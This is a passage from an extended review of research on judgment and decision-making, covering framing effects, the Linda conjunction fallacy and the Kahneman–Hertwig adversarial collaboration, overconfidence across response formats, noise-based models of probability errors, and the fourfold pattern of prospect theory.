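| Gain version | Loss version | Chose the gamble, gain | Chose the gamble, loss | Gap |
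|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 saved, or the gamble (standard) | 400 die, or the gamble | 24% | 48% | +24 |
| 200 saved and 400 not saved, or the gamble | 200 do not die and 400 die, or the gamble | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| 200 saved, or 2/3 chance that none are saved | 400 die, or 1/3 chance that none die | 11% | 82% | +71 |
| 400 not saved, or 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 200 do not die, or 2/3 chance that 600 die | 62% | 21% | −41 |

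With the same facts and the same gain and loss labels, the framing effect can therefore be three times its usual size or large in the opposite direction. DeKay and Dou can predict most of this by scoring each option's description +1 if it mentions only good outcomes, −1 if only bad ones, and 0 if both. They then subtract the sure option's score from the gamble's. The higher the result, the more people choose the gamble. It is −1 for the standard gain version and +1 for the standard loss version, −2 and +2 in the third row, and +2 and −2 in the last row.

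Experiments that shortened the gamble's description but left the sure option unchanged had found similar results. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) repeated one of these experiments. In such studies, the framing effect typically disappears when the gamble mentions only the outcome that involves 600 people, and grows when it mentions only the one that involves nobody.

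By this scoring, the second row of the table should show no gap, because both options are fully described in both frames. But there was a gap of 10 points, which was clearly statistically significant. Converted from odds to d, it is about 0.26, compared with 0.59 for the standard version. So more than half of the usual effect, but not all of it, seems to depend on what the descriptions leave out.

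Earlier researchers may have missed the remaining effect because their samples were small, mostly under 100 people for completely described options. DeKay calculated that a comparison with 120 participants would detect a small effect (d = 0.2) only about 20% of the time, compared with 84% for 480 participants, roughly the number he had. The earlier samples were therefore too small to safely conclude that the effect disappears. Sampling error may not be the only reason the results differed, since many of the earlier studies took place in other countries and some used quite different tasks.

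DeKay suggests that the remainder comes from the word "not". Saying that 400 people "will not be saved" is an indirect way of stating something bad, and it sounds milder than "no people will be saved". When he estimated from the data how much milder, the result implied that the effect with matched descriptions should be about 39% as large as the standard one, and the leftover effect was no longer significant. He added this idea after planning the study, so it needs a new test, though it also fitted the two samples from 2024 well.

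An "at least" reading predicts much the same pattern as the scoring of good and bad sides, because when half of the description is missing, people can also imagine that things turn out better or worse than stated. The choices in the table don't distinguish between these explanations, and the gap in the second row is a problem for both.

A less famous problem from 1981 avoids most of these difficulties. Tversky and Kahneman described a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage. Before it began, players chose what they would get if they reached that stage: $30 for sure, or an 80% chance of $45. Another group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same two gambles, since 80% of 25% is 20%. One participant in ten played for real money. In the two-stage version, 74% chose the $30, compared with 42% in the other. It is hard to see how an "at least" reading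 could produce this difference, and neither version omits a bad outcome that the other includes. The $30 looks certain in the two-stage version, although a player who chooses it has a 75% chance of winning nothing.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent sentences. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this information leakage. They argue that speakers tend to describe something by whichever property is higher than expected, so the choice of description is evidence about which property that is.

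In an experiment published in 2006, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. The experimenter then asked for either the "half-full" cup or the "half-empty" cup. Both descriptions fitted both cups, but participants were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full when asked for the half-empty one. The wording carried information about the earlier water level.

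If speakers behave like this, listeners can reasonably draw conclusions from their choice of wording. Suppose doctors quote a survival rate rather than a death rate 60% of the time when a treatment does better than usual, and 30% of the time when it does worse. By Bayes' rule, hearing a survival rate doubles the odds that the treatment is better than usual. A patient who likes the treatment more after hearing "80% survive" than after hearing "20% die" may be making a reasonable inference from the doctor's wording.

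Kühberger applies the same idea to the disease problem. Someone who says 200 people will be saved implies that this is more than one might have expected, and so recommends the programme. He concludes that framing effects are evidence of how communication works, not of irrationality.

This goes further than the evidence. The cup experiment shows that wording can carry information, but not that participants in the disease problem relied on it. They were already told to expect 600 deaths without a programme, so they had less to learn from the wording. Experimenters normally assign frames at random, in which case the wording carries no information. A direct test would be to tell participants that a coin toss had selected the wording, so that they had no reason to infer anything from it. If the framing effect survived, information leakage could not be its main cause.

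Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven after pecking a key. The birds then chose between a key that always gave four pellets and a key that gave two or six with equal probability. Four pellets are a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven, and the starlings' choices shifted in much the same way as people's do. A speaker's intention or a missing clause can't explain this shift, because the birds were not responding to words. But the experiment used training to change what the birds expected, whereas the disease problem changes only a few words, so the two effects may have different causes.

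### Risky choices, attributes and goals

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing. In 1998 Levin, Schneider and Gaeth distinguished it from two other kinds of framing experiment. Attribute framing relabels a single property and involves no gamble. Goal framing describes either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it.

| Kind | Example | Typical d |
|---|---|---|
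| Risky choice | The disease problem | About 0.6 |
| Attribute | Beef that is "80% lean" or "20% fat" | 0.47 in 25 studies of food |
| Goal | "Screening raises your chance of early detection" or "skipping it lowers your chance" | About 0.1 |

Most of the evidence on attribute framing finds an effect, but there is less of it. The food studies that Kühberger describes found a large effect on attitudes (d = 0.82) and almost none on what people intended to do (d = 0.05). Similarly, anchors changed doctors' estimates of risk but not their choice of treatment. The framing effect also shrinks or disappears when people have tried the product. A food company that writes "80% lean" on the packet may make people think better of the beef without selling more of it. Surveys and prompts to AI evaluators involve the same choice between a positive and a negative label.

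Goal framing has the weakest support, despite much research on health campaigns. Its small effect fits poorly with the popular idea that losses simply weigh more heavily than gains. If they did, messages about losses should be much more persuasive than messages about gains.

Many studies of "framing" belong to none of these kinds. Of 380 papers from 1997 to 2007, about 60% dealt with emphasis framing, and only about 20% used versions meant to be equivalent. In emphasis framing, one article might present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act and another as government spending. If readers of the two articles disagree, they are not being inconsistent, because they have read different arguments.

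It is doubtful that one mechanism explains the effects in all the equivalent versions. Prospect theory's account of the disease problem depends on attitudes to risk, and judging a packet of beef involves no gamble. The simplest way to explain both would be to treat the disease problem as attribute framing of its sure option. Kühberger and Gradl found some support for this. When people rated each option on its own, the frame changed ratings of the sure option but had little effect on ratings of the gamble. In DeKay's data, however, the gamble's description mattered nearly twice as much as the sure option's. The two results are compatible, because framing can change little about a gamble when the description always includes both outcomes, and DeKay often removed one of them. But his finding means that the framing of the sure option doesn't explain the whole effect.

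Another account, Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory, holds that people reduce the numbers to a gist. In the gain frame, A becomes "some people are saved", which looks better than B's "some are saved or nobody is". In the loss frame, "some die" looks worse than "some die or nobody does". The theory also explains many of the variants, but like the scoring of good and bad sides, it predicts no effect when both options are fully described. When Huizenga and colleagues turned four theories into formulas and compared them, most people's choices fitted a mixture of several. Kühberger, who has worked on the question for decades, thinks even risky-choice framing has no single source.

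### When one person sees both frames

Nearly all of these experiments compare different people, but if the two groups are alike, the gap between them gives the minimum share of people who would have chosen differently in the other frame. The 50-point gap in 1981 means that at least half of the students would have. With a gap of 24 points, the minimum is 24%, and the other 76% may be consistent.

James Druckman put both frames in the same sentence, describing the sure option as saving 200 people while 400 die, and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger points out that this might be due to including both numbers or both verbs. DeKay's completed options gave both numbers but used only one verb in each frame, and a reduced effect remained, which suggests that the verbs have some influence of their own.

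Outside experiments, people more often hear one frame and then the other. Sparks and Ledgerwood (2017), in *When good is stickier than bad*, found that the first frame can weaken the effect of the second. People were harder to sway after seeing the negative frame first when a loss was at stake, and after seeing the positive frame first when the gains were unfamiliar. Hearing both frames therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral view, because the order matters.

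Tversky and Kahneman also gave 150 people two decisions on one page and told them to look at both before answering. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two preferred options, which 73% chose, give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two options, which only 3% chose together, give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens.

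This result is stronger than the disease problem's in one respect, because the same people made both choices and no preference for risk or safety can justify ending up $10 worse off in every case. When another group saw the two combinations already added up, all 86 people chose the better one.

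## Conjunction errors and overconfidence: what the response format changes

In the last of those framing problems, everyone chose the better pair of gambles once the experimenters had added up the options. The conjunction fallacy and overconfidence can also shrink or disappear when researchers ask for the answer in a different form. Gigerenzer used both results as evidence against Kahneman and Tversky in an argument that ran from 1991 to 1996 and became heated.

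### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and has a degree in philosophy. As a student she cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 Canadian undergraduates which of two statements was more probable:

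- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and also an active feminist.

Of these students, 85% chose the second option. It can't be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and a 90% chance that she is a feminist if she is one, the chance of both is 90% of 5%, or 4.5%. A conjunction, meaning two things together, cannot be more probable than either of its parts, and the same rule applies to the bets on a wet and windy day.

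Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by representativeness, and that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. They asked some students to rank eight statements by how well Linda fitted each one, and others to rank the same statements by probability. The correlation between the two sets of average ranks was .98. When the researchers left out the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

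### Other ways to read the question

The wrong answer might be reasonable if people understood the question differently. Next to the longer statement, "Linda is a bank teller" may seem to imply that she is not a feminist. Gigerenzer, in his 1996 reply, cited studies suggesting that between 20% and 50% of participants read it this way. Another 10% to 20% seemed to read the longer statement as a conditional, meaning that Linda is a feminist if she works as a bank teller. He also noted that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and a feminist bank teller is the more plausible character.

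Tversky and Kahneman had foreseen some of these objections and tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to follow the conjunction rule.

| Version | Participants | Made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate how likely each statement is | 119 | 82% |
| Rate them, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
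| Choose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate them (graduate students who had taken statistics) | 64 | 36% |

The "whether or not" wording rules out the reading in which the bank teller isn't a feminist, and it lowered the error rate by 25 percentage points. Some of that fall may have come from the mention of feminism, which seems to have made the statement sound more like Linda. When separate groups rated the statements on a nine-point scale, the "whether or not" version averaged 3.9 and plain "bank teller" averaged 3.3, although the two mean the same thing. Most people still made the error in the betting version, which avoids the word "probable".

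Tversky and Kahneman also asked 103 physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91% of their rankings put the combination of an unlikely symptom and a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. The instructions said that a patient could have several of the symptoms. When the researchers asked 62 of the physicians how they had understood the question, 60 said they had judged whether each symptom would be among the patient's symptoms, not whether it would be the only one.

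The most convincing version of the conjunction experiment omits the words "probable" and "and". Students chose a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The main choices were red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, so the shorter one is always the better bet. But the longer one contains more green and so looks more like the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, about the same share as among those who only imagined playing.

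Interviews suggested that few of these students had noticed that one sequence contained the other. When Tversky and Kahneman explained this to another group, 76% accepted the argument. Only 35% accepted the equivalent argument about Linda. Misreading probably explains a fair amount of the original 85% in the Linda problem, but it is hard to see what the dice players could have misread.

### Asking for a number of people

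Asking for frequencies reduces the error more than any change of wording. In another problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a health survey of men in British Columbia. When students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% did so. The rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before estimating the combination.

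That extra estimate also reduced the error, from 65% to 31%, among students who answered in percentages rather than counts. So counts are one of several ways to make people notice that one group is part of another. Some evidence suggests that probabilities work about as well as counts if they also refer to a definite group of people, which fits findings on nested groups in Bayesian problems.

The response format also affects how often people make the conjunction error in the Linda problem. In experiments by Klaus Fiedler in 1988, 91% and 83% of participants made the error when they ranked probabilities, compared with 22% and 17% when they estimated how many women like Linda would fit each description.

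All these participants saw both descriptions. Kahneman and Tversky's 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, quoted in Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reports an experiment in which some participants saw only one of the two. Three groups of Stanford students estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted various descriptions. In the group that judged both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule. But when separate groups judged the two descriptions, the estimates were significantly higher for feminist bank tellers.

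In a 1983 experiment, students estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and their median answer was 13.4. Others estimated how many seven-letter words would have n as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has n in that position. Both questions were about frequency, yet the error was large. Asking for frequencies seems to help people correct one answer in light of another, and to do much less to change an answer they give on its own.

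### Two opponents run an experiment together

Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, thought the Stanford result came from the word "and". Someone who says "we invited friends and colleagues" means everyone who is either a friend or a colleague. Participants who read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way should give a high number.

The effect could appear even if only a minority of people read "and" as "either". Suppose people think that 20 in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and 60 are feminists. The conjunction rule then allows at most 20 who are both, but anyone who reads "and" as "either" should answer at least 60. If three in ten people answer 60 and the rest answer 20, the average is 32.

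In Munich, Hertwig found that students' average estimates were 132 in 1,000 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". About 30% of those who saw the "and" version asked the experimenter what it meant.

Kahneman agreed that "and" could be ambiguous but doubted that it had misled his participants. He and Hertwig tested the question together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in what they called an adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, report three experiments in which each participant judged only one of the descriptions at issue. The crucial phrase was "bank tellers and are feminists", which can't easily mean "either". Hertwig predicted that this phrase would remove the conjunction effect, but Kahneman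 predicted that it would not. Both expected "bank tellers who are feminists" to remove it.

In the first experiment, participants also judged an irrelevant "filler" description, high school teachers. The effect appeared with "and" and with "and are". It also appeared with "who are", which neither side had predicted. Hertwig then proposed an experiment without fillers, and Kahneman proposed one with five fillers that participants ranked before giving numbers. The table shows the average estimates per 100 women like Linda, and those from a later replication.

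| | One filler | No filler | Five fillers | Replication, no filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58 | 48 | 48 | 58 |
| Bank tellers | 25 | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 40 | 30 | 26 | 19 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40 | 22 | 23 | 20 |

Hertwig's prediction held in his own experiment, and Kahneman's held in the other two. A second sketch, of a bohemian man called James who might be an artist or a Republican, gave no effect in the first experiment. Without fillers, the results were what Hertwig's theory predicts. "Republicans and artists" got an average of 43, almost as many as artists alone, while "Republicans and are artists" got 20, the same as Republicans alone.

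Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect and had mattered less in the first and third experiments. Kahneman said that the second experiment had completely surprised him, and accepted that people override representativeness under some conditions. They agreed that fillers make the effect more likely by leading people to compare descriptions, but they still disagreed about why. Kahneman thought that people analyze a description more carefully when they see it alone, and so notice what "and are" implies. Hertwig stressed that the choice of fillers could make the effect appear or disappear.

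Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the version without fillers on 1,032 people online. For Linda, both phrases gave a conjunction effect of about half a standard deviation, with no difference between them. This counts against Hertwig's theory. It also fits poorly with Kahneman's explanation of the second experiment, because the effect appeared even though people judged a single description. The original difference between the phrases was too large to attribute to chance, especially for James, so some unidentified feature of the participants or the procedure presumably mattered.

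Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson had meanwhile checked directly how people understand "and" in problems like Linda's. Most people took it to mean both things together, and still made the error. Together with the replication, this is strong evidence against the idea that "and" explains the effect, though it isn't evidence against the other misreadings.

The replication found no conjunction effect for James. The average estimate was 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republicans who are also artists. These estimates satisfy the conjunction rule but are not very sensible together. Participants thought that 36 in 100 men like James were artists, so if being a Republican made no difference to being an artist, six or seven would be both. Tversky and Kahneman had argued that breaking the rule is only an extreme case of a more common tendency to overestimate whatever fits the description.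 The rule is useful to experimenters because it exposes an error even when nobody knows the true numbers, but people who follow it may still give estimates that are far from correct.

### One person's confidence, measured three ways

In a typical overconfidence experiment, people answer questions such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and say how confident they are in each answer, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. They are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 100% confident, and about 75% of the time when they say 90%.

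Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting added a second question in 1991. After every 50 items, they asked people how many they thought they had got right. Gigerenzer reports the results of two experiments:

| | 80 people | 97 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in each answer | 67% | 72% |
| Answers correct | 52–53% | 56% |
| Own estimate of answers correct | 52% | 52% |

The same people were overconfident by about 15 points when they rated their confidence in each answer, but slightly underestimated how many answers they had got right. These are averages, so some individuals may have been much too high or too low. Gigerenzer argued that the 15-point gap is not an error, because confidence in a single answer differs from a frequency over many answers, and on the frequentist view probability applies only to the frequency.

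But the two measures are connected for anyone who accepts that single answers can have probabilities, because the number of correct answers a person should expect is the sum of their confidence in each answer. Someone who is 67% confident on average over 50 questions should expect 33 or 34 correct answers, but the participants expected 26. Their estimate of the total was more accurate than their confidence in individual answers, but it also showed that the two were inconsistent, which the confidence ratings alone could not show.

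Gigerenzer and his colleagues had a good explanation for why people's confidence in single answers needn't agree with their estimate of their total score. To compare two cities, people look for a cue, such as whether one of them is a capital. To estimate their total score, they think about how they have done on similar tests, so they draw on different memories. This implies that the estimate is accurate only if the test is about as hard as previous ones, and that people should underestimate their score on an unusually easy test.

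A third format asks for ranges and typically gives the worst results. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 test with air distances and other quantities, people set limits that the true value should have fallen beyond 10% of the time, but it did so 24% of the time. A range between two such limits would have contained the true value only about 52% of the time, instead of the intended 80%.

Some of the difference between ranges and other formats is just arithmetic. Suppose someone's estimates of air distances have errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 km, but they believe the standard deviation is 55 km. A range with an 80% chance of containing the truth would extend 128 km either side of their best guess. Theirs extends only 70 km, so it contains the truth 52% of the time.

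Suppose the same person is instead asked whether each distance is more or less than a stated number. If the number is 50 km below their guess, they will be 82% confident that the distance is greater, and right 69% of the time. If the stated numbers are typically about as far from their guesses as the truth is, their confidence will average 84% and they will be right 75% of the time. The same mistaken belief about their errors therefore makes them overconfident by 28 points when they give ranges and by 9 points when they answer two-choice questions. If they then recall that they usually get three-quarters of such questions right, they will estimate their total score accurately.

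So comparing the size of overconfidence across formats as though the points were interchangeable makes little sense. But the arithmetic doesn't explain everything. Someone who underestimates their own errors should also be overconfident when giving odds on values supplied by other people, yet the people who did this in 1974 were too cautious.

### Tricky questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting also suspected that experimenters had been choosing questions that mislead people. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, illustrate this with the 20 largest cities in Australia. Their example is a person who is asked which of two cities is larger, knows only that Canberra is the capital, and assumes that capitals are larger than other cities. Canberra appears in 19 of the 190 possible pairs. It is smaller than five cities (Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth and Adelaide)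 and larger than the other 14, so the rule gives the right answer in 74% of those 19 pairs. If this person is 75% confident whenever they use the rule, they are almost perfectly calibrated.

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 pairs with Canberra | 75% | 74% |
| Five pairs where Canberra is larger, five where it is smaller | 75% | 50% |
| Only the five pairs where Canberra is smaller | 75% | 0% |
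| All 190 pairs, guessing when neither city is Canberra | 53% | 52% |

In the second row, the person looks 25 points overconfident, even though the test looks fair because the rule is right half the time. An experimenter who wants interesting questions will tend to pick ones with surprising answers, which are the ones where a sensible rule fails.

To test this, Gigerenzer and his colleagues drew pairs at random from the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. People were right 71.7% of the time and 70.8% confident. With a selected set of general-knowledge questions, they were right 52.9% of the time and 66.7% confident.

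The random questions were also much easier, and people are generally more overconfident on hard questions. Dale Griffin and Tversky argued in 1992 that this difference could explain the result. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson addressed the objection in 2000 by reviewing 130 data sets. Overconfidence was large on average with selected questions and close to zero with representative ones, and according to Hertwig and Ortmann the gap remained after controlling for difficulty. Hertwig was on one side of this dispute, but the review covers far more evidence than the original experiments. Random error in people's ratings can also make hard questions seem to produce overconfidence.

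Representative sampling doesn't remove every bias of this kind. Winman used it to study hindsight bias, in which people who already know an answer overestimate how likely they would have been to get it right. The bias appeared on 42% of selected questions and 29% of representative ones. Average overconfidence near zero on two-option questions also doesn't show that people give wide enough ranges when they estimate a quantity.

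For predicting a person's errors, it matters more that the questions resemble the cases the person will face than that they are fair. A specialist who mostly sees patients whom other doctors couldn't diagnose is like someone answering only questions about Canberra and Sydney. Rules that worked well on ordinary patients may fail on these, and the specialist's overconfidence would be real even though the selection of patients had caused it.

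### What the argument of 1991 to 1996 settled

Gigerenzer's 1991 article, *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that the supposed errors don't violate probability theory, because many statisticians refuse to assign probabilities to single events, and that the errors largely disappear when people judge frequencies. It also argued that the heuristics were so poorly defined that they could explain almost anything after the fact. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that people make these errors with frequencies too. They added that they had discovered the effect of frequencies on conjunction errors themselves, and that Gigerenzer had attributed views to them that they had never held.

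The claim about single events has held up worst. A statistician who refuses to assign a probability to Linda being a bank teller can still say how often a sequence will turn up in repeated sets of 20 rolls. Most people bet real money on the less likely sequence. Gigerenzer replied that Fiedler had largely removed the error in the dice problem by asking for frequencies. That may be true, but it concerns how to prevent the error, not whether the answer is an error.

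Both sides were partly right about frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky were the first to find that asking for frequencies reduces conjunction errors, and Gigerenzer had cited them for it. The reduction is large when people can compare their answers. But conjunction effects remain when different people judge each description, and three people in four still fail Bayesian problems stated in natural frequencies. By 1996 Gigerenzer was saying there was "no doubt" that frequency judgements can fail, and that he and his colleagues had proposed models of when they would.

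He also objected that different people's answers can't violate a rule of consistency, since nobody has contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to saying that a trial can't show one drug to be better than another because no patient took both. Their analogy holds for inferring how people judge. A trial can establish an average effect even if each patient takes only one drug, and the estimates for Linda are likewise evidence that people judge by resemblance. But, as with the blackboard sums, the inconsistency was between groups, not within any one person's answers.

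Neither side is clearly right in its complaints about misrepresentation. Kahneman and Tversky accused Gigerenzer of an "unqualified claim" that frequencies cure base-rate neglect, although he had published work on the limits of frequency judgements. Gigerenzer wrote that the discussion section of their 1983 article never mentioned the frequency effect, but that section does say that "minor variations" in the health survey had a marked effect, without saying what they were. They also disagreed about how many of the biases in the 1974 article concerned the probability of single events. Kahneman and Tversky said two out of 12, and Gigerenzer counted five out of 13.

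His complaint about vagueness has held up better than the other two, although representativeness can be tested. Researchers can ask one group how well Linda fits each description and use the answers to predict another group's probabilities, with a correlation of .98. Kahneman and Tversky argued that because researchers can measure representativeness, they need not define it in advance. But researchers can't tell from measures of resemblance when people will set it aside and apply the conjunction rule. Kahneman did not foresee the result of the experiment without fillers, and his later explanation did not predict the 2021 result.

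Gigerenzer's side offered more precise theories. Its theory of cues correctly predicted that overconfidence would fall when experimenters sampled questions at random. Hertwig's theory of "and" made an equally clear prediction, but the largest test so far has contradicted it.

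## Errors that noise and confusion can produce

Both sides of that argument treated wrong answers as clues to how people reason. But some wrong answers may just be slips, because people misremember, lose concentration or misunderstand the task. Averaging many answers doesn't cancel out slips near the end of a scale, because there is more room for error on one side than on the other. If an event has a 2% chance, for example, people can overestimate it by a lot but underestimate it by at most two percentage points.

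### How random slips turn into a bias

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, turned this idea into a model. They assume that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and that they misread each memory with a small probability d. Suppose someone remembers 100 winter days, two of them snowy, and d is 0.1. On average they will miss 0.2 of the snowy days and wrongly count 9.8 of the other 98, which makes 11.6. For a true probability p:

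average estimate = (1 − 2d)p + d

With d at 0.1, answers to the Harvard medical problem would average 11.6% instead of the correct 2%, and answers to Edwards's poker chip example would average 87.6% instead of the correct 97%. A person who reasoned correctly but answered noisily could seem to neglect the base rate in the first problem and to be conservative in the second.

Costello and Watts apply the model only to simple probabilities, not to Bayesian updating, so this extends their argument. To bring 97% down to the roughly 75% that Edwards's participants gave, d would have to be as high as about 0.23. The extension also doesn't explain why almost half of the Harvard group answered 95%. Misread memories pull the average estimate towards 50% but never past it, and they would scatter people's answers instead of clustering them at one wrong number.

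The formula also explains why people's estimates for the parts of an event usually add up to more than their estimate for the whole. For n parts that can't occur together, the average excess is (n − 1)d. If someone separately estimates the probabilities of four such causes of a delay, and d is 0.1, the four estimates will add up to an average of 30 percentage points more than the estimate for the whole group. For two events that cover every possibility, such as snow and no snow, the errors cancel and the two estimates add up to 100% on average. Experiments have found both patterns. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the excess by saying that listing the parts draws attention to them, but they needed a separate assumption to explain why such pairs add up to 100%.

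Noise can also produce conjunction errors. In this model, the average estimate for two things together can't exceed the average for one of them, but a single pair of estimates can come out in the wrong order. Suppose someone remembers 200 women like Linda, of whom ten are bank tellers and nine of those are feminists. With d at 0.1, the estimates average 14% for bank tellers and 13.6% for feminist bank tellers, and each typically varies by about two percentage points from one attempt to the next. By chance alone, this person will rate feminist bank tellers as more common than bank tellers about 41% of the time. This rate rises towards a maximum of 50% as the two true probabilities get closer.

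### Testing the noise account

Costello and Watts's main test uses combinations of estimates in which the errors should cancel. Suppose 30% of days are wet, 60% are windy, 20% are both, and 70% are at least one of the two. The first two figures add up to 90%, and so do the last two, as probability theory requires. With d at 0.1, the average estimates are 34%, 58%, 26% and 66%. Each estimate is wrong, but both pairs still have the same sum, 92%.

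In two experiments, people's estimates followed this pattern closely. Costello and Watts also built combinations in which exactly one d should be left over, and found about the same bias in each. It is hard to see why separate heuristics for the four judgements would produce errors that cancel so closely. Costello and Watts also cite evidence that people make conjunction errors where representativeness cannot guide the answer, such as questions about imaginary aliens.

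But some experiments have found error rates above the 50% ceiling. Costello and Watts argue that misreadings inflated the 85% error rate in the original Linda problem, and that better controlled studies find rates between 10% and 50%. Their argument doesn't explain the 65% error rate in Tversky and Kahneman's dice game, or the 2021 replication in which the averages of separate groups still broke the conjunction rule for Linda.

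Costello and Watts point out that the ceiling disappears if people misread memories of combinations more often than memories of single events. The averages could then also break the conjunction rule. But the errors in the wet and windy example would no longer cancel in general, removing the best evidence for the model.

Passing the cancellation test doesn't establish that the cause is noise, either, because any process that moves all four estimates the same fraction of the way towards 50% would pass. Zhu and colleagues proposed one such process, the Bayesian sampler, in 2020, and *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) discusses it alongside the noise model. In this account, people read their memories correctly but recall only a few, and they adjust for the small sample. For example, someone who recalls eight winter days, none of them snowy, might add one imaginary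 snowy day and one imaginary dry day, and so estimate the chance of snow as one in ten rather than zero.

If people remember N cases and add β imaginary cases on each side, their average estimate is (Np + β) ÷ (N + 2β). With eight remembered cases and one imaginary case on each side, this is 0.8p + 0.1, the same as the noise model gives when d is 0.1. The two accounts therefore predict the same averages but differ in whether people are making mistakes or sensibly correcting for a lack of evidence.

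The simple noise model predicts that repeated answers vary by the same amount whatever the probability, while the Bayesian sampler predicts that they vary most when the probability is near 50%. If the sampler uses eight remembered cases, the standard deviation of its answers is 14 percentage points when the true probability is 50% and 4 points when it is 2%. Researchers have to ask the same person the same question many times to tell the two models apart.

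### One set of answers, two opposite biases

Noise can also make one person look both underconfident and overconfident. Suppose the true chance of rain is 90% on 100 days and 10% on another 100. Someone can tell the two kinds of day apart, but a fifth of the time they write 10% when they mean 90%, or the reverse. On the days with a 90% chance, their answers average 74%, so they look underconfident. If a researcher instead looks at the days on which they wrote 90%, it rained on only 74% of them, so they look overconfident.

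Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that a single set of real judgements could show either conservatism or overconfidence, depending on how the answers were grouped. Edwards grouped answers by the correct probability and found conservatism, while researchers who study overconfidence usually group them by how confident people say they are. This difference could explain some of the apparent conflict between the two literatures.

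### The fourfold pattern

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and later applied to the disease problem, also covers the prices people put on gambles. Most people will pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of $100, and more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. When the gain or loss is likely, both tendencies reverse. Economists call this the fourfold pattern. Prospect theory explains it by probability weighting, in which people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller.

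The choices behind prospect theory have replicated well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* repeated the 1979 questions with more than 4,000 people in 19 countries. According to Inter Press Service's *the science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), the answers to nearly every question matched those from the 1970s.

But careless answers can produce the same pattern when people put a price on a gamble. Suppose that the prices on offer run from nothing up to the full prize, and some participants pick one at random:

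| Gamble | Expected value | Fourfold pattern | Average random answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | Too high | $12.50 |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | Too low | $12.50 |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | Too low | −$12.50 |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | Too high | −$12.50 |

A small share of random answers can shift the average. If 80% of participants value the first gamble at exactly $2.50 and the other 20% answer at random, the average is $4.50, although the median is still $2.50.

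### Lotteries without the risk

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea tested whether the fourfold pattern has anything to do with risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as a set with $25 in each of 90 boxes and nothing in the other ten. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one box opened at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they received the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $22.50 for certain.

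Participants compared each set with a list of sure amounts that rose in $1 steps, and the point where they switched gave their valuation. In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. A mirror involves no risk, so someone's attitude to risk can't justify valuing it at anything other than its exact worth.

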